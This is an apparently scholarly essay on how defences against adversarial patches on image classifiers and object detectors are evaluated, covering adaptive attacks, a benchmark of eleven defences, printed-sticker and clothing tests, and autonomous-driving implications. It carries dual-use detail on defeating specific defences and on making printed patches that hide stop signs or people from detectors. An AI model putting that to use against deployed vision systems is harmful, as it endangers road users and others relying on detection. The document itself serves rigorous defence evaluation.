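In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) attacked both defences, using the same classifiers as the designers had: Inception v3 for LGS and VGG19 for DW. They restricted patches to the corners of the image. Their attack was a many-step version of the fast method that Kurakin and colleagues had used on printed pictures. They first ran it ignoring the defence, which largely reproduced the published results, and then ran it with the defence included in the calculation.

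| Defence | Attack | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | Ignores the defence | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS | Accounts for the defence | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| DW | Ignores the defence | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| DW | Accounts for the defence | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The figures are the classifier's accuracy. Neither attack needed anything elaborate. For DW, Chiang and colleagues used BPDA with the simplest replacement, a function that changes nothing. For LGS they calculated the gradient through the smoothing formula itself. The division into blocks and the 0.1 threshold have no useful derivative, but the multiplication does, and that was enough. (The results persuaded them to work on defences with proofs.)

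LGS assumes that a patch must contain sharp changes. Ordinary patches do, but only because nothing in an ordinary attack discourages them. If the attacker includes the smoothing step in the optimisation, the search takes into account that sharp edges will be darkened and can move towards patterns that still work afterwards. The threshold also determines how much contrast a patch can have without being darkened. The accuracy figures don't show whether the new patches were smoother or survived the darkening, but either would defeat the defence.

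DW's assumption fails for a similar reason. A patch optimised against the undefended classifier concentrates its influence in one place because nothing penalises this. When the attacker includes DW in the optimisation, a patch that DW masks no longer causes an error, so the attack keeps searching for one that does.

The LGS designers missed this in their own adaptive test for two reasons, though it is unclear how much each contributed. They aimed for a specific wrong label, while Chiang and colleagues had the easier goal of causing any wrong label. They also used the change-nothing version of BPDA, which assumes that the cleaned image looks much like the original, but LGS is supposed to make the patch look completely different.

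The same problem seems to have recurred in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024), which tested LGS on Inception v3 with BPDA and patches covering 5% of the image, and reported 55.5% accuracy. Chiang and colleagues had already reduced accuracy under LGS to 3% with patches covering 4%. An attack described as adaptive can therefore be much weaker than one already published.

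### A benchmark of eleven defences

Many newer defences protect object detectors, which locate objects in a scene as well as name them. The usual attack is a patch that a person wears or carries so that the detector misses them. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared eleven defences under the same conditions in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They used 13 attack methods against 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, then applied each type to 1,000 images.

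The main metric was average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or reports people who are not there. A reported box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one enough. A higher AP after an attack means a better defence, though AP is not the same as robust accuracy.

Nine of the defences have no proof of robustness. The table gives their average scores against hiding attacks across the 11 detectors, and the lowest score for any combination of patch and detector.

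| Defence | What it treats as a sign of a patch | AP without a patch | Average AP under attack | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 92.7 | 30.7 | |
| NutNet | A network trained to rebuild clean images rebuilds it badly | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | It differs from its surroundings in meaning and appearance | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | It resembles patches seen in training | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
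| LGS | Neighbouring pixels differ sharply | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Adyolo | It resembles patches seen in training | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | It resembles patches seen in training | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | Its pixel values are highly disordered | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | It causes unusually strong activity inside the detector | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | Two cleaned-up versions of the image disagree there | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 |

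NutNet, PAD (Patch-Agnostic Defense) and NAPGuard have similar average scores, but their lowest scores differ more. NutNet takes 71 milliseconds per image, while PAD takes about 30 seconds, which is too slow for use in a moving car.

The rows for LGS and DIFFender need some care. Zheng and colleagues kept LGS's method of finding patches but replaced its darkening with the blanking-out they used for the other defences. Most current attacks favour smooth patches, so darkening areas according to their contrast no longer removes them. Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild DIFFender from incomplete code, so its poor score may partly reflect the reconstruction.

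Some earlier papers judged a defence by how accurately it outlined the patch. NAPGuard was by far the most accurate, but NutNet, which was only average, protected the detector better. An evaluation should therefore measure whether the detector still finds the person.

Zheng and colleagues also tried an "appearing" attack, which makes the detector report a person where there is none. PAD and NutNet stopped it completely on all six detectors. Adyolo had almost no effect, and on most of the detectors it was slightly worse than no defence. Because only one attack method was tested, these results support only a limited conclusion about appearing attacks in general.

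The two defences with proofs, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, scored about 69 in a separate comparison that used one patch per scene and the YOLOv3 detector. PAD, NAPGuard and NutNet scored about 87. All five were tested against one fixed attack, so the scores don't show how far the 87 might fall under a better attack.

### Patches unlike those in training

Two of the attack methods use image generators to produce patches that look like pictures of dogs. Most of the defences barely helped against these patches. NAPGuard raised average precision (AP) by 40.5 points against AdvPatch, a conventional and visibly strange pattern, but by only 7.8 and 2.8 points against the two types of dog patch. SAC (Segment and Complete) raised AP by 18.5 points against AdvPatch and by essentially nothing against the dog patches.

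Naturalistic patches such as the two dog patches are hard to find, but in these tests they were much weaker attacks than AdvPatch. With no defence, AP was 73.5 and 71.2 under the dog patches and 33.9 under AdvPatch, so a defence had far less to restore under the dog patches. With each of the six defences compared, the detector still found people about as well under a dog patch as under AdvPatch, or better.

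Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and conventional patches. This counts against other researchers' earlier suggestion that natural-looking patches evade defences because their fine detail resembles the rest of the scene. Zheng and colleagues also found that conventional patches are statistically similar to one another and that the dog patches are not, and concluded that a defence trained on one group doesn't recognise the other. A set of patches made with TC-EGA against the YOLOv2 detector fits this explanation. These patches don't look natural, but they are statistically unlike the other conventional patches, and they also got past NAPGuard and Adyolo.

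A retraining experiment supports the explanation. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their larger collection, leaving out two patch types designed for clothing, and tested the defences on those two types.

| Defence | AdvCloak: AP before and after retraining | AdvTshirt: AP before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.2 → 71.3 | 34.3 → 64.5 |
| Adyolo | 18.3 → 22.4 | 8.2 → 37.5 |
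| NAPGuard | 52.2 → 73.2 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

SAC's jump from 4.2 is remarkable because its training had not included this type of patch. The starting figure is at least as important, because it shows that SAC as originally published was nearly useless against a rectangular patch that another group had designed without trying to defeat it. All the retrained scores are for patches prepared in advance, and someone who wanted to defeat the retrained SAC could make a new patch.

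### Photographed patches

For a physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 types of patch and took 540 frames with a phone. They varied the light, the distance (3, 6 or 9 metres) and the angle, from straight on to fully side-on. The attacks weakened with distance, and the defences worked better in brighter light. The defences were least effective within about 30 degrees of straight on, where AP was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles.

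Defences that had done well on digital images generally did well here, except PAD. It found the patches, but it also tended to mistake the people for patches and blank them out, so the detector could not find them. This problem was not apparent in the digital tests, where PAD had lowered AP on clean images by little more than one point.

None of the 30 patches was adaptive, and the 540 frames provide only 18 per patch to cover every combination of light, distance and angle. That is enough to reveal a fault as obvious as PAD's, but not to rank defences that perform similarly.

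### The adaptive attacks in the benchmark

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng and colleagues reused the adaptive attacks that the designers of SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet had published against their own defences, according to the paper's supplement. For those five defences, the benchmark's adaptive tests can therefore be no more demanding than the designers' own.

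The researchers made new attacks for the rest. Adyolo and NAPGuard are networks with usable gradients, so the researchers added their output to the attack's loss function to reward patches that the defence misses. The attack on LGS rewarded smooth patches. PAD was harder to attack because it uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that divides an image into objects, and the researchers considered its gradients impossible to trace. They instead required the patch to match its surroundings in meaning and appearance, since PAD looks for regions that do not.

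Adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC but had little effect on PAD. They weakened NutNet, the best defence against fixed patches, more than they weakened DIFFender. LGS was easier to bypass than Zmask or Jedi, which detect properties that the researchers believe a patch needs in order to work. The researchers conclude that defences are relatively robust if they rely on complex or random models, or on properties common to all patches.

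"Relatively robust" needs to be read alongside the fixed-patch results in the first table, where DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi had the three lowest averages and so had less room to fall. A small drop under an adaptive attack doesn't make a bad defence better than one that falls from good to mediocre.

### Robust, or only hard to attack?

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to the complexity of SAM, which makes attacks difficult to optimise. This plausibly explains why their attack failed, but an attack on a defence with masked gradients would fail for the same reason. Difficulty in finding a successful patch doesn't establish robustness, which depends on whether such a patch exists.

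Their attack on PAD was also harder than necessary. Making a patch blend in with its surroundings takes away much of what makes it effective, so the attack may have failed because of its own restrictions. Several other attacks would help to settle the matter:

- SAM is a neural network, so it has gradients of its own. An attacker could calculate them and use BPDA for any surrounding step without a useful derivative.
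- An attacker could train a small network to imitate PAD's masks, attack that, and then try the resulting patches on the real PAD.
- A query-only attack needs no gradients at all. At 30 seconds per image, though, 10,000 queries would take about three and a half days, so a tester may well give up too early.
- An attacker who wants to hide a person could try to make PAD blank out the person. PAD already does this by accident in photographs.

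If PAD seems robust only because its gradients obscure its weaknesses, at least one of these attacks should do far better than the blending attack. If they all fail, even with more steps and several restarts, there is much stronger evidence that PAD is robust.

Even patches that were not adapted to PAD provide some evidence against it. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested patches made on YOLOv2 against PAD and NAPGuard. Both defences did well on INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs common in this research. On four high-resolution collections, PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and the complexity of SAM offers no protection if PAD does not find the patch. After PAD processed the images, the attack's success rate fell slightly on two of these collections (in one case from 60.0% to 57.3%) and rose on the other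 two (in one case from 38.4% to 50.7%). NAPGuard's score for finding patches fell from 99.5 on INRIA to between 42.9 and 58.2 on the high-resolution collections.

### The case of DIFFender

DIFFender is a better test of the claim about randomness, because its designers have published detailed results. The defence adds random noise to the image and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove it, once with a text prompt and once without. The two results are largely the same in the natural parts of the scene but differ inside a patch. DIFFender averages the difference over three repetitions, applies a threshold to get a mask, and uses the diffusion model to repaint the masked region.

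Wei and colleagues tested DIFFender on 512 images that the undefended classifiers had labelled correctly. Their adaptive attack took 100 steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), calculating gradients as if DIFFender's threshold left values unchanged. With DIFFender, Inception v3 had 91.4% accuracy on clean images and 88.3% under an adaptive version of the patch attack by Brown and colleagues. Wei and colleagues attribute part of this robustness to the diffusion model's randomness.

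The attack settings in the main text do not mention EOT, the usual answer to randomness. Several of the results also suggest that the attack was too weak:

- With Swin-S, a newer classifier, accuracy was 93.8% on clean images and 94.5% under attack. The difference is only about four images, which random noise could explain, but an attack that leaves accuracy where it was has achieved nothing. The same attack left the undefended Swin-S with 1.6%.
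- Accuracy rose from 86.1% to 88.3% as the patch grew from 0.5% to 5% of the image. A good attack should do at least as well with the extra space.
- RHDE, an attack that places realistic stickers and was not adapted to DIFFender, reduced accuracy to 53.5% on Inception v3. Yet it is much the weaker attack on the undefended classifier, leaving 39.8% accuracy where the other leaves none.

The third result may have occurred because the RHDE stickers look natural and have irregular shapes, which makes them harder to detect. But in that case, the adaptive attacker should have produced something similar.

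*IAP* (2025) describes almost invisible patches made against the undefended classifier. It reports high success rates for them against all six defences it tested, including DIFFender, SAC, Jedi and DW. In the same test, even the conspicuous toaster patch of Brown and colleagues succeeded 35.5% of the time against DIFFender.

A tester could find out with fairly little computation whether DIFFender's protection comes from randomness. Wei and colleagues also tested a version that blanks out the masked region instead of repainting it, and accuracy under the adaptive attack was still 84.0%, so most of the measured protection comes from finding the patch. Finding the patch takes one denoising step each time, far fewer than repainting, so it is practical to average the gradient over many random draws. An attack that worked only with the noise fixed would show that randomness was the obstacle.

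The same paper casts doubt on Jedi, which Zheng and colleagues considered relatively robust because making a patch less disordered also makes it less effective. Against one adaptive attack, Jedi kept 67.6% accuracy on Inception v3. Against another, LaVAN, it kept 20.3% on Inception v3 and 12.1% on Swin-S. These models were classifiers, and Zheng and colleagues used detectors, but if all effective patches are disordered, Jedi's accuracy should not depend so heavily on which attack made the patch.

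### Later attacks on NAPGuard and others

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that NAPGuard's designers had not tested it against adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues did so by adding a loss term that penalises patches NAPGuard can find. They also attacked LGS by calculating gradients directly through it, and SAC and Jedi by treating the cleaning step as if it changed nothing. Each defence protected an adversarially trained detector that scores 96 AP without an attack. None of the older defences scored above about 47 AP, averaged over two patch attacks and two attacks that cover a person's clothing.

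Zhang and colleagues' own defence, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), scored 68.7. It blurs regions with unusually strong contrast at any of several scales. As its designers, they had an interest in seeing ASD's rivals do badly, but they also tested ASD fairly hard, trying three adaptive attacks on it and counting only the most successful.

The first attack followed the gradient through the whole defended system and left an ordinary detector with 71.7 AP. The second added a penalty for contrast that ASD would detect, and did no better. ASD ignores contrast below a known threshold, so the third attack restricted every pixel in the patch to a narrow band of mid-range values, which kept the contrast below that threshold. AP fell to 58.8.

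The first attack could have chosen any patch in that narrow band, and it had working gradients, but it still did not find one as good. A capable attack can therefore fail for reasons other than masked gradients. When Zhang and colleagues combined ASD with the adversarially trained detector, the contrast penalty became the most effective of the three attacks, at 88.0 AP, and the narrow band became the least effective, at 92.7. A tester who used only the best attack from the first experiment would have overstated the combined defence's AP under attack by almost five points.

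## From simulated patches to printed objects

In all the adaptive attacks on patch defences described so far, the testers added a pattern to an image file or a computer model of a person, but never printed it. A physical-only defence is claimed to work against stickers and clothing in front of a camera, so an evaluator needs to know how well digital tests predict results with physical objects.

### From the file to the camera

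Printing changes a pattern's colours, because a printer can reproduce only some of the colours that a file can hold, and those only approximately. A patch that spans 80 pixels at 5 feet spans 10 at 40 feet, so it loses detail with distance. The pattern also looks narrower from an angle, and half as wide from 60 degrees to the side. Lighting changes its brightness and contrast, and the camera adds blur, noise and compression.

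These effects can ruin an attack that ignores them, but Eykholt and colleagues advise defenders not to count on that, since attackers can include them in their calculations. The usual method is EOT, the averaging technique that also defeats random defences. Here the randomness comes from the viewing conditions, and the attacker looks for one pattern that works well on average across them:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[J\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big]$$

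$T$ is a collection of random transformations $t$, such as rotating, shrinking or darkening the picture. $J$ measures how far the classifier $f$ is from giving the label $y^*$ that the attacker wants. At each step the attacker averages over a few transformations drawn at random. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) draw eight per step for up to 5,000 steps. Their transformations include rotations of up to 20 degrees either way and brightness changes of up to a quarter.

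Eykholt and colleagues used a fuller version for their stop-sign stickers:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\|M_x\cdot\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

The mask $M_x$ is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, which keeps the pattern on the sign. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, discourages large changes. The images $x_i$ come from $X^V$, which combines real photographs of the sign under varied conditions with synthetic variations of them. If the sign is rotated in one of these images, $T_i$ rotates the pattern to match. The researchers included real photographs because they suspected that synthetic transformations would miss some physical effects.

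NPS is the non-printability score, which Sharif and colleagues introduced for their eyeglass frames. It compares every colour $\hat p$ in the pattern, a set written $R(\delta)$, with every colour $p'$ in a set $P$ that the printer can reproduce:

$$\mathrm{NPS}=\sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\ \prod_{p'\in P}|\hat p-p'|$$

A colour that exactly matches a printable one adds nothing to the score, because one of the distances multiplied together is zero. Suppose a printer has only two shades of grey, 0.2 and 0.8. A pattern colour of 0.5 adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, while 0.75 adds 0.55 × 0.05, or about 0.03. Minimising the score therefore moves the search towards shades that the printer has.

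Yuan and Zhang tested how much each of these techniques helps. They optimised patches for a single view and checked them from many others in rendered scenes. Without EOT, the patches almost never worked outside the original view. Wide-ranging EOT helped a great deal, mostly through its geometric transformations. Training only on blur, noise and compression, or only on reduced camera resolution, left success rates near zero in most conditions. If a defence has been tested only on printed patches made without EOT, the patches it stopped may have been ones that would have failed anyway.

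In the same experiment, changing the weight on the non-printability score had little effect. This is weak evidence against the score, because nothing was printed and so the colours were not distorted.

### The laboratory and the road

When Eykholt and colleagues did their tests, there was no standard way to evaluate a physical attack, so they proposed two stages. In the laboratory stage, the tester photographs a clean sign and an altered one from the same set of distances and angles. The success rate is

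$$\frac{\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}\big[f(\mathcal{A}(c^{d,g}))=y^*\ \text{and}\ f(c^{d,g})=y\big]}{\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}\big[f(c^{d,g})=y\big]}$$

where $c^{d,g}$ is the photograph of the clean sign from distance $d$ and angle $g$, $\mathcal{A}(c^{d,g})$ is the matching photograph of the altered sign, and $y$ is the true label. The formula leaves out any position from which the classifier misreads the clean sign, since the sticker can't take the credit for an error that would have happened anyway.

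This is sensible for measuring an attack, but it can flatter a defence. If a defence makes the classifier misread every clean sign beyond 30 feet, all those positions drop out of the calculation, and the attack's success rate may fall even though the system has become worse. An evaluator who uses the formula should report accuracy on clean signs next to it. (Robust accuracy does not have this problem, because it counts those positions as errors.)

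In the road stage, the tester films while driving towards each sign, then applies a similar formula to sampled frames. Laboratory tests show which distances and angles defeat a sticker, and road tests show whether it works under the combined blur, changing size and changing light of footage from a moving camera. The stop-sign stickers were less successful on the road than in the laboratory, but similar stickers for a second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, were slightly more successful on the road (87.5% against 80%).

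The road test was fairly undemanding, with a straight track, and the researchers did not control the lighting in either stage. To check whether their choice of frames mattered, they kept every fifteenth frame instead of every tenth and found no significant change.

### What a simulated test can show

Physical tests are slow, so most evaluations simulate the attack. Whether the simulation is good enough depends on what the simulated attacker can do.

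Let $P(x)$ contain every image that a camera could record after a real attacker had altered the scene $x$, and let $S(x)$ contain every image that the simulated attacker can produce. If $S$ contains all of $P$, then

$$\mathrm{RA}_S(f)\ \le\ \mathrm{RA}_P(f)$$

because a larger attack set can only lower robust accuracy. A defence with a robust accuracy of 70% in such a simulation would have at least 70% against real objects.

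Evaluators can measure only an upper bound on $\mathrm{RA}_S$, so a measured 70% in simulation may be higher or lower than the robust accuracy against real objects. The measurement supports the claim about real objects only if the simulated attack searched well.

A defence's failure in simulation also does not by itself show that it would fail against printed objects. The successful image may belong to $S$ but not to $P$, because simulated attackers often have advantages that real ones lack, such as perfect colours or a patch that faces the camera whichever way the object turns. The failure refutes a claim about the simulated attack set, but to refute a claim about printed objects, someone has to print the object or give good reasons to think that printing would not matter.

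The more serious difficulty is that $S$ rarely contains all of $P$. A simulation that pastes flat rectangles does not include a pattern projected onto a sign with a lamp, a sticker wrapped round a curved bumper, or a shirt that folds as its wearer walks. Yuan and Zhang list several effects that their method leaves out, including lighting changes, shadows, weather, motion blur, printing faults and surface reflections. Such effects may weaken an attack, but they could also help it. A shadow across a patch, for example, could hide it from a defence that looks for strong contrast. The defence can also behave differently on photographs, as PAD did when it blanked out people in Zheng and colleagues' physical test.

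One printed object that reliably fools the defended system is a counterexample that can't be dismissed as unrealistic, as a simulated patch might be. A failed physical attack is harder to interpret because the object may be a bad print, so the tester has to show that it fools the undefended model under the same conditions.

### How realism changes an attack's measured strength

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) was the first large attempt to make simulation more realistic for road signs. It takes 14,651 signs from street photographs and estimates how a patch stuck to each one would look, using the sign's outline to infer perspective and its brightness and contrast to infer lighting. If $P$ now stands for the patch's pixel values, the relit patch is $\alpha P+\beta$, where $\alpha$ adjusts contrast and $\beta$ brightness.

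They compared this with the simpler method common in earlier work, which pastes a patch onto a clean drawing of a sign and puts the drawing on a photographic background. The table gives attack success rates for a patch 10 inches square, on a version of the benchmark that sorts signs into 11 groups by shape and size. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the sign or assigned it to the wrong group.

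| Detector | Drawn signs | Real signs | Drawn signs, with adversarial training | Real signs, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 22.6% | 0.1% |

Tests on drawn signs overstated the attack's strength about twofold against ordinary detectors and by far more against adversarially trained ones. They also poorly predicted which kinds of sign were most at risk. Lighting accounted for much of the difference, and the geometry of the patch mattered less. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, attack success rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN.

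Hingun and colleagues suggested, with justified caution, that adversarial training may be enough to stop real patch attacks. Against two patches of 10 by 20 inches each, roughly the area that Eykholt and colleagues had used, the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOF still failed on 53.6% and 64.3% of the real signs. The trained DINO detector performed better with patches than without them, which the researchers attributed to overfitting to the training patches. They then tried stronger attacks, including a separate patch for each sign, but the attack success rate against DINO rose only to 2.7%.

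The benchmark is still a simulation, so the researchers checked it by photographing 44 signs with and without a real patch and comparing the real patch with the rendered one. The best lighting method had a typical error of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 28 steps out of 255. That is probably tolerable for a bold patch, but it is larger than the maximum change that Kurakin and colleagues allowed their attacker.

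Yuan and Zhang's *AdvScene*, from May 2026, moves the camera as well. It turns photographs of a real place into a three-dimensional model that can be drawn from any position, fixes a patch to a surface in the model, and records the positions from which the patch works. They checked it in seven scenes containing road signs and household or office objects, with about 305 photographs per scene. They photographed the objects with printed patches attached, then redrew each view in the model from the same camera position. They also tried the common shortcut of warping a flat patch and overlaying it on the picture. The target was a single undefended image classifier.

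| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
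| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All views | | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Yuan and Zhang emphasise the third row, where the overlay predicted frequent success for a patch that almost never worked. For someone testing a defence, it is more worrying that the overlay understated the printed patch's success in six of the eight groups, by as much as 16 points. An evaluation that relied on overlays could credit a defence with stopping attacks that the simulation had already weakened.

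AdvScene did much better overall, and the paper reports 99.3% consistency with the physical results. But that figure compares two overall averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene overstated success by 15 to 17 points, and the researchers sensibly restricted their main conclusions to shorter distances. The physical results are also a little odd, because at steep angles the patch worked best of all from 1 to 3 metres and hardly ever from closer up. With only seven scenes, one or two objects may dominate some of the groups.

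The larger experiments that followed used 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes. Patches usually worked near the view the attacker had optimised them for and became less effective as the camera moved away from it. In the driving scenes, the decline was uneven because a car passes a sign on one side. Two detectors that looked equally vulnerable from one position could differ in vulnerability from another, so a single success rate depends heavily on the camera's position.

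### A 100% result in the physical world

Zhang and colleagues' paper on their spectral-decomposition defence, ASD, contains a good digital evaluation and a weaker physical one. They attacked ASD adaptively on digital images. For the physical test, they used existing videos of people wearing two kinds of adversarial clothing, AdvTexture, which has a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT, which looks like camouflage. The clothing's makers had designed it to attack an undefended Faster R-CNN detector.

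ASD combined with an adversarially trained detector scored 100 AP on both kinds of clothing. The table compares the filmed results with those from adaptive attacks on computer-rendered people.

| Defence | AdvTexture, rendered and adaptive | AdvTexture, filmed | AdvCaT, rendered and adaptive | AdvCaT, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| ASD alone | 15.9 | 85.9 | 4.7 | 19.0 |
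| Adversarial training alone | 29.1 | 99.0 | 39.6 | 100 |
| Both | 70.1 | 100 | 54.6 | 100 |

The filmed result supports the narrow claim that the defended detector finds people whose clothes were designed to fool a different, undefended detector. The first row shows that the clothes worked on their intended target, so this was a fair test of unadapted attacks, and several other defences failed it.

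The test on printed objects provides almost no evidence of what ASD contributes, since adversarial training alone scored 99 and 100. ASD alone scored 19.0 on the camouflage clothing. The rendered tests provide better evidence for ASD, since adding it to adversarial training raised the scores by 41 and 15 points.

Zhang and colleagues argue that printing and filming weaken attacks, which makes the digital test the harder one. That is often true, but it can't easily explain a rise from 54.6 to 100. In the first row, the attacks targeted the undefended detector in both settings, and moving from rendered people to filmed ones barely helped the detector. This comparison is rough, because the people and scenes differed and an attack that strong may have still worked after being weakened. Most of the rise probably occurred because nobody had designed the filmed clothing to defeat the defence.

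Nobody has yet filmed people wearing clothes printed with patterns optimised against the complete defence. A test should also include the same people in plain clothes and in clothes designed against the adversarially trained detector alone, to separate the effects of the fabric, the training and ASD. If the defence still scored near 100 against the adapted clothes, the physical claim would be much stronger. A score near 55 or 70 would show that the existing videos had greatly overstated the defence's robustness. Until someone runs this test, the rendered scores are the more cautious estimate of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows it. The existing physical test also used only clothing, not printed patches.

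### Does fooling a detector fool the car?

A successful physical attack may still be harmless if the rest of the system ignores or corrects the error. Researchers were arguing about this in 2017, after the group behind the stop-sign stickers published an early version of its work. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu and colleagues reported that the altered signs did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN, two standard detectors. A detector has to find the sign in the whole image and can't place a box around it very accurately, so Lu and colleagues argued that a successful pattern would have to work across many combinations of size, angle, position and light.

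Their experiment was a fair reply to anyone who thought that the stickers would stop a self-driving car. But like other non-adaptive tests, it was weak evidence of robustness, because the stickers had not been designed to fool a detector. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues extended their method to YOLO v2, causing it to miss stop signs indoors and outdoors at distances of up to 30 feet. They left open the question of moving vehicles. Both sides had a point, since the original attack did not carry over to detectors but an attack designed for detectors worked.

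*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reported a similar result for whole driving systems. It put three existing attacks and four detectors into a full pipeline that also tracks objects, plans a route and controls the vehicle, and measured outcomes such as collisions instead of detection errors. Limitations in the existing attacks kept them from strongly affecting the whole system, so the researchers designed SysAdv, an attack that takes the rest of the system into account.

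Evidence from commercial cars is mixed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a production car's sign-recognition system in real driving, although the attackers had no access to its model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on a range of commercial systems. Some of these attacks worked every time against particular functions, but that success did not generalise, and overall success was much lower than expected.

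The 2024 study suggests that one major reason is "spatial memorization", a common design in which the system remembers where it has seen a sign. Suppose a car takes 20 pictures as it approaches a stop sign, and a sticker hides the sign in 90% of them. If the pictures were independent and one sighting was enough for the car to remember the sign, the sticker would succeed on only $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of approaches. Under the same assumptions, a fake sign that fools the detector in just 10% of pictures would enter the car's memory on about 88% of approaches. Errors in neighbouring pictures tend to occur together, so the real effect would be smaller in both cases. The success rate per picture can still greatly overstate the threat from stickers that hide signs and understate the threat from fake signs.

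A defence for a detector should therefore have its own results, and any claim about vehicles should come from tests of the whole system. If the tracker or the car's memory provides part of the protection, it is part of the defence, so the adaptive attacker should know about it.

### Counting trials instead of frames

Physical tests can produce impressive numbers of images from very few trials. Zhang and colleagues analysed 192 frames for each kind of clothing, but these came from six videos, with 32 frames each. Frames from one video share the same wearer, garment, place and weather, so the second frame tells the tester much less than a second video would. A standard correction from survey statistics is

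$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the total number of frames, $m$ is the number per video and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a video. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 192 frames are worth about 12 independent ones. If every frame in a video gives the same result, they are worth six.

The difference is large when a defence never fails in testing. With 192 independent successes, a tester could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 1.5%. With six, the limit is 39%. Even six may overstate the number of independent tests if the actors all wore the same printed garment, because a second print might work better or worse.

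Some papers give too little information for this calculation. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) claim high real-world success rates for their printed patches. They support the claim with photographs of the detector's output, but do not report how many objects, frames or trials they used. The photographs show that the attack can work, but not how often it does. A defender who found that these patches failed would have no measured success rate to compare that result with.

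An adequate report of a physical test should state:

- how many different objects the testers made, with the printer and material, and whether they designed the patterns against the complete defence
- the distances, angles, lighting, weather, camera and speed, with results for each condition as well as the average
- how many independent trials there were, meaning separate placements, drives or recording sessions, and how many frames came from each
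- how the defended system did with unaltered objects, and how the undefended system did with the same altered ones

The number of drives and printed signs can be modest. Twenty short drives on different days, with several separately printed signs, would be better evidence about a defence than a thousand frames from one drive.

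## What happens when the attack leaves the stated setting

The tests described so far mostly used the kind of attack that the defence was designed to stop. A real attacker may instead use a bigger patch, patterned clothing, a faint change to every pixel or a written instruction. The BlurNet paper, which proposes an early defence for road-sign classifiers, also reports that the defence performed badly against an attack it was not designed to stop.

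### How BlurNet works

In *BlurNet*, Raju and Lipasti (2019) wanted to stop one attack, the RP2 stickers that Eykholt and colleagues had designed for stop signs. They first compared the frequencies in pictures of a clean sign and a stickered one. Sharp edges and fine detail are high frequencies, while gradual changes are low ones. The frequencies looked similar in both pictures, so blurring the picture seemed unlikely to remove the stickers' effect.

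The difference was clearer inside the network. The first layer applies a set of small filters to the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each point. Neighbouring numbers are normally similar, but the stickers caused sharp spikes, so BlurNet smooths the maps before they reach the second layer.

Averaging each number with its neighbours in a 5 by 5 square reduces an isolated spike of height 1 to 1/25. But it doesn't change the middle of a raised area at least five cells wide, or a small increase across the whole map. An attacker who knows about the smoothing should therefore look for broad, gradual changes.

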